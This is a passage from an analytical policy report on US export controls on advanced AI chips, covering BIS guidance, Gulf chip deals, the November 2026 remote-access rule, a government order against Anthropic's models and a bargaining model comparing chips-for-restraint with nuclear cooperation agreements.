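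The more serious uncertainty was about the 2023 requirement for a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same section as the new worldwide one for the most powerful chips, but left it where it was for weaker chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that if BIS was no longer enforcing that section, the old requirement might have lapsed along with the new one. Under the interpretation most favourable to exporters, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for Nvidia's most powerful one.

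An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on May 29, 2026, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). It alleged that Chinese companies now had unrestricted access to the most advanced chips. Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 license requirement had remained in force throughout, because the decision not to enforce covered only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added.

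Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that lawyers saw the guidance as a clarification and not a new restriction, though Beijing criticised it. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump administration officials argued among themselves that week about whether their own policy had left a gap.

BIS's position meant that it was enforcing the old requirement through stricter text created by the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the 2023 version, a seller broke the rules only if it knew about the Chinese parent, but Hogan Lovells points out that under the new text a seller could be liable without knowing.

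It is unclear how many chips reached Chinese subsidiaries this way, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* repeats a guess of hundreds of thousands from a single unnamed South China Morning Post source. If that guess is right, the number is on the same scale as Epoch AI's estimate of all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. BIS let data centres keep using the chips "until further notice".

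### Chip agreements with the Gulf states

The Trump administration replaced the quotas with separate deals, starting in the Gulf. On a visit in May 2025, Trump announced an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates and plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. Even if all the chips were H100s, one year's imports would be ten times the country's three-year quota, and if they were GB300s, nearly 40 times.

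In return, according to the White House, the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules more closely with America's, to guard against diversion, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. The security promise resembles the government assurances in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the investment promise resembles the rule's requirement that US operators keep half of their computing power in the United States, except that the foreign partner pays.

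Saudi Arabia's deals centred on Humain, a new AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In May 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s.

These were plans, and chip exports to both countries still needed licences under the 2023 controls. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and that new licences in September allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so the new allowance was equivalent to roughly 19,000 H100s. Later that month the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent in other chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

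Each of those authorisations works out as follows:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100 equivalents

This is more than two and a half times the quota for a country, but close to what the AI Diffusion Rule offered approved operators. A foreign company with national approval could have reached 120,000 H100 equivalents in one country in early 2026 and 170,000 by the middle of the year. G42 and Humain got this amount by negotiation, without the rule's 19 published paragraphs of conditions, so other companies could not see what they would have to do to get the same.

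The licences limit shipments but do not show that any took place. In July 2026 BIS made future shipments to the Emirates easier through the exemptions described earlier for government agencies and listed companies. Alongside these deals, Trump created the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and services to foreign buyers.

### Sales to China and the replacement that Commerce withdrew

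In January 2026 BIS also eased its policy on China. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if the seller met a list of conditions. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, but its Blackwell chips do not.

One condition in the Federal Register limited a company's shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50 per cent of what it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A company that had supplied 400,000 H200s to American data centres could sell up to 200,000 to China, about 3.2 billion TPP, or four Tier 2 quotas. The limit applies to each product separately, so it stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

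Sellers also had to show that the exports would not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, but BIS has no practical way to check this screening inside China.

The policy also brought in money. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government could tax these chips as imports, because most come from Taiwan and BIS required laboratories in the United States to test each shipment before it went on to China.

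Commerce drafted a worldwide replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. According to press reports in March 2026, the draft would have required permission to export advanced chips to almost any country, with a light review for small orders. For the largest projects, of around 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's government would have had to offer security commitments or invest in American AI. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft would have set stricter conditions for larger quantities, but the conditions would have depended more on the size of the project than on the country. Commerce withdrew the draft later that month.

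### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS released it in mid-November and published it on November 19, when it took effect. It is 132 pages long, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the document is an interim final rule that BIS issued without asking for comments first. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

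Days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over the Megaspeed affair, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is strange for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and BIS did not explain it.

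The rule mostly uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" because Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, required agencies to replace the older term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and the new term does not mean that BIS is regulating a more powerful kind of system.

The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the country quotas, the small-order exception and ECCN 4E091. Morrison Foerster identifies two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS kept. One is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies send controlled chips and related technology to manufacturers without a licence for each shipment. The exception matters more now than when BIS wrote it because Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where companies package chips and assemble servers, are subject to a new licence requirement.

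BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that reach, BIS might have had no authority over a shipment from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan, even if the data centre planned to rent the chips to a Chinese company.

Since early 2025, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have grounds to conclude otherwise. BIS has now left fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country subject to licence requirements. The aim is to stop Chinese designers from ordering AI chips from foreign factories by describing them as something else.

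### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

For most of the world, the repeal restored the 2023 rules. Exporters need a licence for China, the Gulf states and the other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from certain close partners. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The secretary of commerce can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

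Four of the five countries are in Southeast Asia, where the best-documented smuggling cases took place. Brazil's inclusion fits a 2025 warning by two Carnegie analysts that smugglers would move to India or Latin America if BIS closed the Southeast Asian route. BIS can easily add countries to the list, but it has to notice a new route first, and by then smugglers may have moved many chips. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by covering every country at once, but it offended most of them.

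The new requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence or any limit on the number of chips. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, presented this as a gain for the largest American cloud companies. That seems right, because under the AI Diffusion Rule they would have needed security assessments, half-yearly reports and permission to place more than 7 per cent of their computing power in one country.

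Companies from other allied countries did worse. A French or Japanese cloud company could have applied for universal approval in 2025 on nearly the same terms as an American one, or for ordinary licences with a presumption of approval. In Malaysia, it now needs a licence where its American competitor does not. The exclusion may give smugglers a reason to set up an American parent company, but that would put the parent within reach of American prosecutors, and the exporter would name it in its reports.

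Local buyers face a stricter rule than the one BIS repealed, at least for small orders. Under the small-order exception, a Malaysian university could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. It now needs a licence to buy even eight, unless another exception applies.

### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The most important new control covers chips that Chinese companies rent. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out that BIS left in place its old opinion that selling computing power over a network is not an export, and instead controls the chips based on how their owner will use them. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement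 applies wherever the data centre is, in Norway as well as Malaysia. BIS will consider applications case by case.

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

Reaching the same figure takes only about 200 GB300s, fewer than three of Nvidia's racks of 72. The chips that INF Tech rented in Indonesia totaled nearly seven times that figure.

At the training speed assumed in earlier sections, 760 H100s would take about ten years to complete 10^26 operations, and about one year to train the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model uses about 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on roughly 33 trillion tokens, which required about 10^25 operations, half the earlier estimate based on its cost. BIS has set the threshold well below what a Chinese developer needs to train a competitive model quickly. The threshold also restricts running models,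 which the AI Diffusion Rule left almost entirely unrestricted. A Chinese company that wants to serve millions of foreign users from rented chips in Singapore will probably need more than 760 H100s, in which case its provider will need a licence.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. But BIS does not add up what a customer receives from unconnected providers, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of five. This gap is larger for commercial services than for frontier training, because running a finished model on five separate sites is easy, while training one large model across them is slow and awkward.

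It is less clear how BIS will treat a provider with many small Chinese customers. The preamble refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. A provider with ten Chinese customers at 100 H100s each would need a licence if BIS counts them together, but not if it counts them separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be major subjects of the public comments.

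BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. Chinese shopping and social media companies use these systems on a huge scale, and BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. But the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, so a provider would have to monitor what its customer is running or trust what the customer tells it.

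The control still applies after delivery. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence if it later switches to a Chinese customer. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about these existing arrangements legally contestable. An operator that continues an existing service has not exported or transferred anything. That may be why BIS threatens the operator's future purchases and does not call the existing service a violation.

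This deadline matters a great deal in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers have signed long contracts for much of the new capacity. If BIS refuses the licences, operators will have to choose between those contracts and their future supply of American chips. An operator that has already installed all the chips it wants might keep its Chinese customers and wait.

A data centre in Virginia appears to fall outside the requirement, because supplying chips within the United States is not an export. Chinese companies may still be able to rent large numbers of chips there, under American oversight.

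### The two rules compared

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where the most powerful chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from certain partners, plus five named countries |
| Limit per country | 790 million TPP over three years in Tier 2 | None |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence | No general allowance |
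| Companies with easier access | Tier 1 companies and approved operators | US-headquartered companies in the five countries |
| Security at foreign data centres | Detailed standards for approved operators | Set in individual licences, if at all |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Some providers promised not to train models of 10^26 operations or more | Licence above 12 million TPP for most uses |
| Closed model weights | Licence at 10^26 operations | No specific control |
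| Incentives for governments | Up to double the quota in return for assurances | Penalties for tolerating evasion |
| Manufacturers | Licence exception | Kept |
| Foreign-made chips | Worldwide reach | Kept |

The new rule is narrower in most respects. India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland have no quota and need no licence for ordinary purchases, which removes the complaint that Washington had ranked friendly countries. BIS also no longer tries to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest partners. An Indian company that can get the chips can build a data centre of any size and train any model there.

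The lower threshold is only one reason the 2026 rule is stricter on China's use of chips in other countries. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the 2025 worldwide requirement as covering chips in ECCN 3A090.a and products containing them. The control on data centres also covers the weaker chips in 3A090.b. A small provider that used the small-order exception in 2025 would have made no promise about Chinese customers, but it now has to investigate who owns its customers.

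In 2025 BIS offered larger quotas to foreign governments that protected chips. It now warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The countries most exposed to these measures are those that stood to gain from data centres with Chinese customers.

Both rules depend on sellers and operators finding out who their customers are, but the 2026 rule depends on this more because it has no quotas. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the number of chips in the customer's country, which would have limited the damage if the customer lied. Under the 2026 rule, a smuggler who passes as an Indian company with no Chinese owner can order as many chips as they can pay for.

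### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The removal of ECCN 4E091 restored the pre-2025 rules for model weights. An American developer can now send the weights of its best closed model to the Malaysian bank in the earlier example without a licence, as long as it does not know of a forbidden user or purpose. It can probably send them to an ordinary company in China on the same terms.

But the government had already controlled models by other means. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1.

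ECCN 4E091 does not easily account for this, because BIS was not enforcing it, though it was still in the regulations, and it covered sending weights abroad, not using a model over a network. The order took models away from their users, which went much further than the rule the Trump administration had rejected as too burdensome.

The EAR give BIS a more flexible tool, the "is informed" letter. Under several provisions, BIS can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item, customer or destination because of an unacceptable risk that the item will contribute to weapons, military intelligence or certain other uses. BIS does not have to publish the letter, set a technical threshold or add an entry to the control list. Nvidia received one in April 2025, when the administration restricted sales of the H20 to China. These provisions are the most natural legal basis for an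 order aimed at two models from one developer.

It is hard to say what the export is under such an order. Under BIS's old opinions on remote access, using a model over a network is not an export. Unless BIS has changed its position, it would have to argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, or that the developer is supporting a forbidden use. One reason an export control would affect customers inside the United States may be that releases to foreign nationals there can also count as exports. A company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign might have to switch the model off for all of them.

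Anthropic would have had limited ways to test these arguments in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the law that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. The company could still have brought a constitutional claim, but that would probably have taken much longer than the 19 days the models were unavailable.

OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that same June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's title suggests otherwise, and it is partly apt because a developer that knows what happened to Anthropic may not feel free to refuse access.

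Under a normal licensing rule such as ECCN 4E091, a company could know months ahead whether its model would need a licence. After June 2026, it had to guess which abilities would worry officials. But naming models individually lets the government respond to what a model does. An order would work just as well on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which ECCN 4E091 would not have covered.

An order to one company cannot recall a model whose weights are already public. Commerce might put pressure on an American developer before an open release, but it could not have withdrawn Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run without Moonshot AI's help.

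## Whether access to chips can buy restraint

The AI Diffusion Rule was partly an offer of chips in return for restraint. An operator that wanted to build beyond its country's quota had to accept conditions on security, suppliers and training, and a government that wanted a larger quota had to promise to protect the chips. BIS dropped the rule before anyone had to decide whether to accept, but its terms can still help show when such an offer would work.

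### When a government would accept

A government has reason to accept if the bargain is worth at least as much to it as doing without:

pV − c ≥ W

V is the value of access to the chips, after paying for them, and p is the chance that access lasts. c is the value the country gives up through restraint. W is the value of its best alternative, which might be Chinese chips, a different deal with Washington or whatever it can buy without any deal.

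The following numbers are invented. A Tier 2 government values access at $10 billion and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of lasting. Restraint would cost it $2 billion, and its best alternative is worth $5 billion. The offer is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = $6 billion, so the government accepts. Any one of three changes would make it refuse:

| Invented case | pV − c ($ billion) | W ($ billion) | Accepts? |
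|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| p falls to 0.6 | 4 | 5 | No |
| W rises to 7 | 6 | 7 | No |
| c rises to 4 | 4 | 5 | No |

On the original terms, the government stops accepting once p falls below 0.7.

The formula is crude because it treats access as all or nothing, although a country that loses access after three years still had three years of use. It also assumes that the government pays the full cost of restraint even if the chips stop coming. That is about right if a telecommunications company has already replaced its Huawei equipment, but a promise not to train large models is easy to drop. If the government could recover all of c when it lost access, the offer would be worth p(V − c). With p at 0.6, that is $4.8 billion, which is still slightly too little.

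A government can also agree, receive the chips and then break its promise, so the supplier needs some leverage over it after delivery.

### Threat and reward

Before the rule, a Malaysian company could buy advanced chips freely, so Malaysia's best alternative was to keep buying them. With the same invented numbers and 80 per cent chance that free purchase would last, W would be 0.8 × 10 = $8 billion. An offer worth $6 billion would be less than that, so BIS could not have secured Malaysia's restraint by offering chips that Malaysia could already get.

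BIS therefore planned to restrict free purchase first and then offer part of it back. If the restriction cut Malaysia's W from $8 billion to $5 billion, Malaysia would have accepted the offer and ended up $2 billion worse off than before. A Gulf state, which had needed licences since 2023, might have started with a W of $5 billion and would then have gained $1 billion from the same offer. The rule was mainly a threat to Malaysia but offered the Gulf a real reward, at least for companies that could win approval as operators.

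This difference helps explain why friendly governments resented terms that BIS thought generous. It also affected how believable the terms were. Rewards are usually expensive for the side giving them, but American companies make money by selling chips. Carrying out the threat would have cost them money because it meant turning buyers away. They lobbied against it, and a foreign government that followed the dispute in January 2025 could reasonably have guessed that the quotas would not last.

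### Scarcity, duration, cost and alternatives

American chips were scarce and hard to replace, so V was high for anyone with a use for them. Chinese buyers were willing to deal with smugglers to get them. But a larger quota is of no use to a country that will not fill its first one, so the offer could have influenced perhaps only half a dozen governments. Scarcity also limited what BIS could promise those governments, because a licence permits a sale but does not move the buyer up Nvidia's waiting list.

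The rule lasted 118 days from publication to the announcement that BIS would not enforce it. US policy towards an ordinary Malaysian buyer changed three times between January 2025 and November 2026, with BIS announcing a quota, abandoning it and then imposing a licence requirement. A company planning a data centre needs more stability than that. A policy with a 90 per cent chance of lasting each year has a 59 per cent chance of lasting five years. The invented government needed a 70 per cent chance over five years, which requires a yearly chance of about 93 per cent.

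However, most Tier 2 countries kept their access without conditions when the policy changed. For a government that had already accepted conditions to get a larger quota, this would have been almost as bad as losing access. It would have changed its laws and angered its Chinese suppliers to get something its neighbours received without doing either. Accepting conditions is worthwhile only if countries that refuse them get less access.

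The training limits were hardest to accept for recipients that hoped to build a frontier model of their own, so BIS would have found it easiest to get promises from those with no such plans. Such promises still have some value, since plans change, but counting signatories would have overestimated how much the chips had changed behaviour.

Washington also wanted concessions from these countries that were unrelated to how they used AI. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested using chips to get the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries, and to get India to lower trade barriers and replace Russian oil and gas with American. Each demand adds to c. In the invented example, the government would accept a total cost of up to $3 billion, so if US negotiators use $2 billion of that on tariffs and oil, only $1 billion is left for limits on AI.

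China was a weak alternative supplier. It had few chips to export in 2025, and CSIS judged Huawei to be at least one or two generations behind in both performance and manufacturing. The better alternative was another American offer. Trump had won the election before BIS published the rule, and he was known to prefer separate deals, so a government could turn down the Biden administration's terms because it expected better ones from his, even if it had no confidence in Huawei.

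### Whether waiting paid

India, Israel and Poland escaped the quota without making any promises, so they did better than they would have under the rule. Malaysia also did better at first, but in November 2026 its local companies lost the right to buy even small numbers of advanced chips without a licence.

The result for the Gulf is less clear. The authorisation that the Emirati company G42 received in November 2025 covered about a third more computing power than the rule would have allowed an approved national operator by then, but that operator's limit would have roughly tripled by 2027. The Emirates also had to promise investment in American data centres. If the country ever receives all the chips in its preliminary agreement, it will have gained a great deal by waiting. If not, G42 may have ended up with terms close to the rule's in exchange for more.

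This is not a fair test of waiting as a strategy. BIS does not appear to have accepted assurances from any government, so there are no early signers to compare with the rest. Most governments did not choose to wait, because the policy changed before they had to decide. They might have given assurances if the quotas had stayed and begun to constrain them.

The rule may still affect the next offer. Governments have now seen terms that Washington presented as firm disappear within months, and will probably include the possibility of this happening again in W.

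Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected separate deals to go wrong, either because American officials gave away valuable technology for minor concessions or because they demanded so much, in so many negotiations at once, that exports stalled. The Gulf authorisations came about six months after Trump's visit, so exports there did not stall completely. It is hard to judge whether Trump got enough in return because the detailed security conditions are not public.

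### The Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium

The United States has traded technology for restraint much longer in civil nuclear power than in chips. American companies need a government-to-government agreement before they can export reactors or reactor fuel. Such agreements are called 123 agreements, after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Nephew (2026) explains in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* that the act sets only minimum terms, and that for about two decades US policy was to ask for more.

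In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted more limits than any earlier partner. It gave up enrichment, which raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which recovers plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the United States and others had argued for years for a system in which a few countries enrich uranium and the rest are assured of fuel.

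The U.S. Government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) allowed the Emirates to receive reactors, components and low-enriched uranium, and the United States promised to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. The agreement also made it easier for the Emirates to buy from other suppliers. Squassoni (2018) told Congress that countries sign such agreements less to trade with the United States than because an agreement is "the price of admission for broader nuclear commerce". The Emirates built their Barakah power plant with South Korean help, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*.

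The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checks that the Emirates keeps its promise. Its inspections must cover all nuclear activity in the country, not only the parts with American equipment. Before the United States would license any exports, the Emirates also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more ways to look for undeclared material and sites. It did so in December 2010, a year after the agreement took effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. If the IAEA stopped inspecting, the United States could send its own personnel.

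If the Emirates broke its promise, the United States could stop cooperating and demand the return of what it had supplied, along with any plutonium or similar material produced with it. The United States would have to pay fair market value for whatever it took back. If the breach was accidental and the Emirates could fix it, the United States would have to try to give the Emirates time to do so.

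The agreement runs for 30 years, and its main controls continue after that for as long as the equipment and material remain usable in the country. The United States also confirmed that the Emirates' terms would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets a better agreement, the Emirates can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own. BIS offered Tier 2 governments nothing comparable in 2025, although a similar clause would have reduced the risk of giving assurances first.

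How much restraint the agreement produced is debatable. The Emirates had already announced in March 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The two governments signed a first version in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to add an explicit ban on both. The country could buy fuel on the world market, so c was low. The agreement mostly made the Emirates' existing policy legally binding, which is still useful because a later government can't quietly reverse it.

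Saudi Arabia said in a non-binding 2008 memorandum that it intended to rely on the market for nuclear fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, but it never accepted a binding ban on enrichment. In July 2026 it signed an agreement with the United States that includes a path to enriching uranium up to 20 per cent and does not require the Additional Protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The association expects the agreement to weaken nonproliferation norms and set a dangerous precedent.

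AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to take effect in December 2026. Enrichment would still depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense. Trump has also insisted that nuclear cooperation requires Saudi Arabia to join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel, although the agreement does not mention this requirement.

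Saudi Arabia therefore got better terms than the Emirates, but it waited 17 years for them, during which the Emirates built a power plant. The Emirates can now ask for talks under its equal-terms clause, though the United States has promised only to consult.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The United States can supply reactor fuel without supplying the means to enrich it, so the customer gets electricity while the dangerous step takes place elsewhere. AI chips don't allow this separation, because the chips that run a bank's customer service chatbot can also train a model. BIS tried to create a separation by forbidding approved operators to train the largest closed models, but it would have had to rely on reports, records and occasional visits to check whether they complied.

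Reactors need new fuel every year or two, which gives their owners a recurring reason to stay on good terms with a supplier, whereas chips keep working for years without resupply. The Emirates' nuclear agreement gave the United States the right to take equipment back, but BIS asked for no such right over chips. Such a right would do little for model weights anyway, because the recipient could keep a copy.

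In one respect, chips should give the supplier more power than reactors do. The United States has never controlled the whole reactor market, and Nephew describes how it failed to persuade the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, to adopt all of its stricter terms. Advanced chips come from a much smaller set of companies, nearly all in the United States or allied countries. If those countries' governments acted together, they could limit a buyer's alternatives, at least until China's chip industry catches up.

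### If the offer had required closed weights

The rule let any developer publish its weights. A government worried about how people might use a very capable open model might want to add a promise to keep weights closed.

A requirement to keep model weights closed would hardly affect a cloud company that trains no models. It would be a much greater burden on a laboratory such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which built its reputation on open releases. Foreign governments would also ask why their developers had to keep weights closed while American ones could publish them, and the First Amendment might prevent the US government from imposing the same requirement at home.

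Enforcement would be harder still, since publication takes minutes and nobody can reverse it. By the time a developer is ready to publish, many of the chips have already arrived. In the invented example, the threat to cut off chips is worth $8 billion before the first delivery, based on an 80 per cent chance of future access to $10 billion in value. Once the country has received $7 billion of that value, the United States can threaten only the remaining $3 billion, and the threat is worth $2.4 billion. If the country's government expects $3 billion in prestige and business from publishing its model, it will publish.

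The supplier could keep more leverage by delivering chips in small batches, or by timing the agreement so that the country needs a new generation of chips soon after its model is ready. It could also rent out computing power instead of selling chips, since a provider can cut off a customer in a day. But the customer could still download and publish a model it had finished training, unless the provider also controlled the weights.

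The value of a promise to keep weights closed also depends on whether other developers do the same. If ten developers each independently have a 95 per cent chance of keeping their weights closed, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten will. The developers most likely to publish a strong model are Chinese, and the rule offered China no chips in exchange for any promise. The United States has since allowed some chip sales to China without asking Chinese developers to keep their weights closed. In Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*, the State Department's Jacob Helberg defended such sales as a way to keep America's lead while spreading its technology. An Indian developer might reasonably object to promising more than a Chinese one.

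### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe proposed a broader bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024), six months before BIS published the rule. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civil nuclear technology. O'Keefe wanted to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or an AI system that its operators can no longer control, and to give poorer countries a share of the gains from AI.

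Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely and acting together to keep dangerous systems away from countries outside the agreement. Regulators would first test models for dangerous abilities, and the agreement would not cover models that lacked them. A central organisation would set standards, and experts and other members would check whether each country applied them, as happens in nuclear safety and anti-money-laundering. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

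In the formula, sharing benefits raises V and joint export controls lower W. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes cheap access to models, computing power reserved for running them, help in adapting them to local needs, and cash. Members in Asia and Europe would also have a formal say in the controls, so a new US president would find it harder to drop the agreement quickly. The United States would have to restrain its own developers too, whereas BIS had mainly set conditions for others, since an American company could train a model of any size at home.

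O'Keefe himself raises several of the strongest objections. A country could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them, so the benefits have to be generous without being easy to misuse. Nobody yet knows whether members could check each other's AI development at an acceptable cost, and nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Governments may be lenient with their own national projects or favourite companies. He leaves open whether China should be allowed to join. Without China, members would restrain themselves while a major competitor did not, but including it would mean trusting a rival with shared technology.

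The benefits may also be too small to secure restraint. Some developing countries think the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology have delivered less than it promised, and China may offer help with fewer conditions. O'Keefe therefore wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what they receive.

Access to a model that runs elsewhere is probably the safest of the benefits he lists. The supplier can cut it off, as with reactor fuel, and the customer never holds the weights. In a July report, CNAS (2025) similarly advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign" frontier computing, which a country controls itself. Remote access would suit a health ministry that wants a good medical assistant, but it would do little for a government that wants to be sure nobody in Washington can switch the assistant off.

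### Falling costs

Even a well-designed bargain becomes harder to sustain as AI gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models how governments might keep a dangerous AI capability from people they do not trust. In the model, each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has shown that something is possible, better hardware, more efficient methods and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce. More actors then find it worth acquiring, and the authorities must monitor more of them.

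This raises W in the acceptance condition. To continue the invented example, suppose a capability is worth $9 billion to the government and would cost $4 billion to develop without American help, which gives the original W of $5 billion. If that cost halves every year, W rises to $7 billion after one year and $8 billion after two. The unchanged American offer stops being attractive after about five months, when W passes the offer's value of $6 billion.

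The United States could respond by offering more or asking for less. V may also grow without any change in the offer, because new chips make further capabilities possible and developing them early may require the latest hardware. A bargain could therefore continue to secure restraint on frontier capabilities after it stops doing so for last year's. Magic's reported fiftyfold saving in training, described earlier, suggests that restraint on older capabilities could end quickly.

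In Sytsma's model, controls fail only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can gain time by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Costs would probably rise more slowly for location checks built into chips than for visits by inspectors.

He recommends using the time to build defences and to control the other things someone needs to cause a particular kind of harm with AI. For a biological weapon, these could include laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available.
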